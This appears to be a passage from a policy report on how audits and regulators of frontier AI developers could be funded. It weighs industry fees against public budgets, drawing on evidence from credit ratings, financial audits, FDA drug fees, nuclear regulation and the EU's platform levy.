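The auditor in this example does better by being lenient. If the state assigns auditors, a critical report no longer puts the contract at risk, so the auditor loses no money by being honest. If the developer still chooses the auditor but inspectors raise the chance of exposure to 15 percent, the expected cost of leniency is $1.5 million, so the auditor does better by being honest in this case too.

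Other industries provide some evidence on each change. Credit rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but now mostly charge the companies whose bonds they rate. Moody's switched around 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did before 1974, and that the gap closed once both agencies charged issuers. The timing is consistent with agencies giving more generous ratings to the companies that paid them, although the agencies were not randomly assigned to charge issuers.

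Companies in the United States still pay for their own financial audits, but their auditors are now inspected. After the accounting scandal at Enron, a 2002 law created a board to inspect auditors and funded it with a levy on listed companies and brokers. Some foreign governments did not let the board inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with those the board could inspect, and found that auditors open to inspection reported serious weaknesses in their clients' accounts more often. Inspections therefore seem to improve audits even when the client pays the auditor.

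### Could Illinois copy Gujarat?

Illinois could collect the audit fees from developers and assign the auditors itself. If there are five large developers and each annual audit costs about $2 million, as estimated earlier, the state would need to collect about $10 million a year, roughly what developers pay now. The legislature would probably have to amend the act, because the state's current levy covers only the cost of administering it.

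Assigning auditors at random would be harder than it was in Gujarat, because few firms know how to audit a frontier developer. Some of those firms may also work for the developer's competitors, and a developer could reasonably object to showing such a firm its unreleased models. The state could let each developer reject one or two auditors for a stated reason and then choose among the rest at random.

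Checking the auditors would also be harder. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant, but whether a developer "substantially complied" with its safety framework is partly a judgment. Inspectors could still recheck the parts of an audit that have definite answers, such as whether the developer ran the tests listed in its framework before a release. This would catch auditors who skipped those checks, but would be less useful when an auditor found a problem and excused it.

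### Fees for reviewing new drugs

Drug regulation is the best-studied example of regulators depending on industry fees. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications, and these fees now provide roughly two thirds of the money for its drug program. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million.

The fees let the FDA hire more reviewers. GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had dropped from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months. It also found that the share of approved drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was almost the same before and after the fees began, at 3.10 percent for 1985 to 1992 and 3.47 percent for 1993 to 2000. Withdrawals are rare, so these figures would not reveal a modest change in safety.

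In return for the fees, the FDA promised to finish most reviews by set deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. Those drugs later had more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe warnings, than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials had disputed some of the data in an earlier version of this research.

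If the finding is right, the deadlines are a more likely cause than the fees, because companies also paid fees for drugs approved at other times. The industry got the deadlines through its influence over the terms of payment. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its goals with the companies that will pay. For its first ten years, the program also barred the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after approval.

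Faster reviews still helped many patients. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to new drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew caused the loss of at most 56,000. The same bargain would be worse for frontier AI if a hurried review could miss a catastrophic risk, because the harm might far exceed that from one bad drug and a later recall might not undo it.

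New York's levy involves no such bargain, because the office does not approve models and so has no approval deadlines to meet. If legislators later required approval before release, developers would have a strong interest in paying higher fees in exchange for faster decisions.

The FDA can collect drug fees only if Congress also provides a minimum amount of tax money. Legislators could copy this safeguard. Without it, they could let fees replace tax money until an agency depended entirely on the companies it regulates.

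### Nuclear and internet fees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, recovers about 85 percent of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges more than $300 an hour for reviews and inspections, and collects an annual fee of over $5 million from each operating reactor. Congress still sets the commission's budget, so a plant owner cannot shrink it by refusing to pay.

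There appears to be no good study of whether this system makes the commission more lenient, but it has been lenient at times. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, but let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to reduce the financial impact on the owner had strongly influenced the decision, though a tax-funded regulator might have made the same decision for the same reason.

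The hourly charges may discourage companies from asking for advice, because more advice means a larger bill. Congress has since cut the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors by about half. An AI regulator that charged by the hour to review incident reports would discourage companies from sending them. The annual fees are also hard to share fairly when the industry shrinks, because each reactor that closes leaves the others with more to pay. Congress capped the annual fee partly for this reason. New York has only a handful of developers to charge, so losing one could noticeably raise the others' bills.

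The European Union charges large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them under its Digital Services Act. The European Commission divides the cost mainly by number of users but caps each company's share at 0.05 percent of its worldwide annual profit, so a company without a profit pays nothing. Meta complained that this left profitable companies to pay a disproportionate share.

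The profit cap would work badly if applied to AI developers. Anthropic would have owed nothing for the first nine months of 2026 because of the net loss described earlier. A charge of 0.05 percent of its $33.2 billion in revenue for that period would have raised $16.6 million.

Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on what the two companies owed for 2023. The court ruled that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a formal regulation, as the act required, rather than in the decisions addressed to each company. It temporarily left the fees in place so that the Commission could correct this.

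New York could run into a similar dispute, though under different law. The RAISE Act doesn't specify the basis for the shares, and a developer with a large bill would have reason to challenge a formula it first saw on an invoice. The office could reduce this risk by adopting the formula as a rule, after public comment, before it sends the first bills.

### Industry money or yearly budgets

Publicly funded agencies risk political cuts, but Congress does not always make the cuts an administration requests. For fiscal year 2026, the administration asked for deep cuts at federal science agencies, including 57 percent at the National Science Foundation, which helps run the AI Forge research program. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that the final bill gave the foundation $8.8 billion, down from $9.1 billion the year before. The administration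 has again asked to cut the foundation's budget by more than half for 2027.

The 2027 budget request would cut NIST by 54 percent, mostly by ending one-time projects that members of Congress had added. Excluding those projects, the cut is about 28 percent. CAISI would grow while NIST as a whole shrinks. Its immediate problem is that its budget has stayed at about $10 million a year while the models it tests have become far more capable.

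A levy could solve that problem cheaply. Obernolte's figure of $100 million a year would be about 0.12 percent of Anthropic's October run rate, even if Anthropic paid all of it. Developers could hardly call the charge unaffordable, and the government could not save tax money by keeping CAISI small.

The levy would not have kept Collin Burns in his job or kept CAISI's reports public. To do that, Congress would have to give CAISI's head a fixed term, limit the reasons for dismissal, and require CAISI to publish its results unless they would help an attacker. The Supreme Court has become more willing to let presidents remove the heads of federal agencies, so the duty to publish may be a more dependable protection than the limits on dismissal.

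Dependence on industry money is most dangerous when the payer can choose the overseer, negotiate its goals or stop paying. A compulsory levy at a rate fixed in advance prevents most of this. However the overseer is funded, companies could still offer its staff better jobs. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and many of the UK institute's staff took a pay cut to join. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it. Higher salaries and a waiting period before such moves would help, though a long one could discourage experts from joining.

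Governments can also reduce both risks by relying on more than one overseer. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. The British findings became public in the same months that the US administration was restricting its own evaluator. But the UK institute sees only what developers agree to show it, whereas the law will require large developers in Illinois to have an auditor from 2028.
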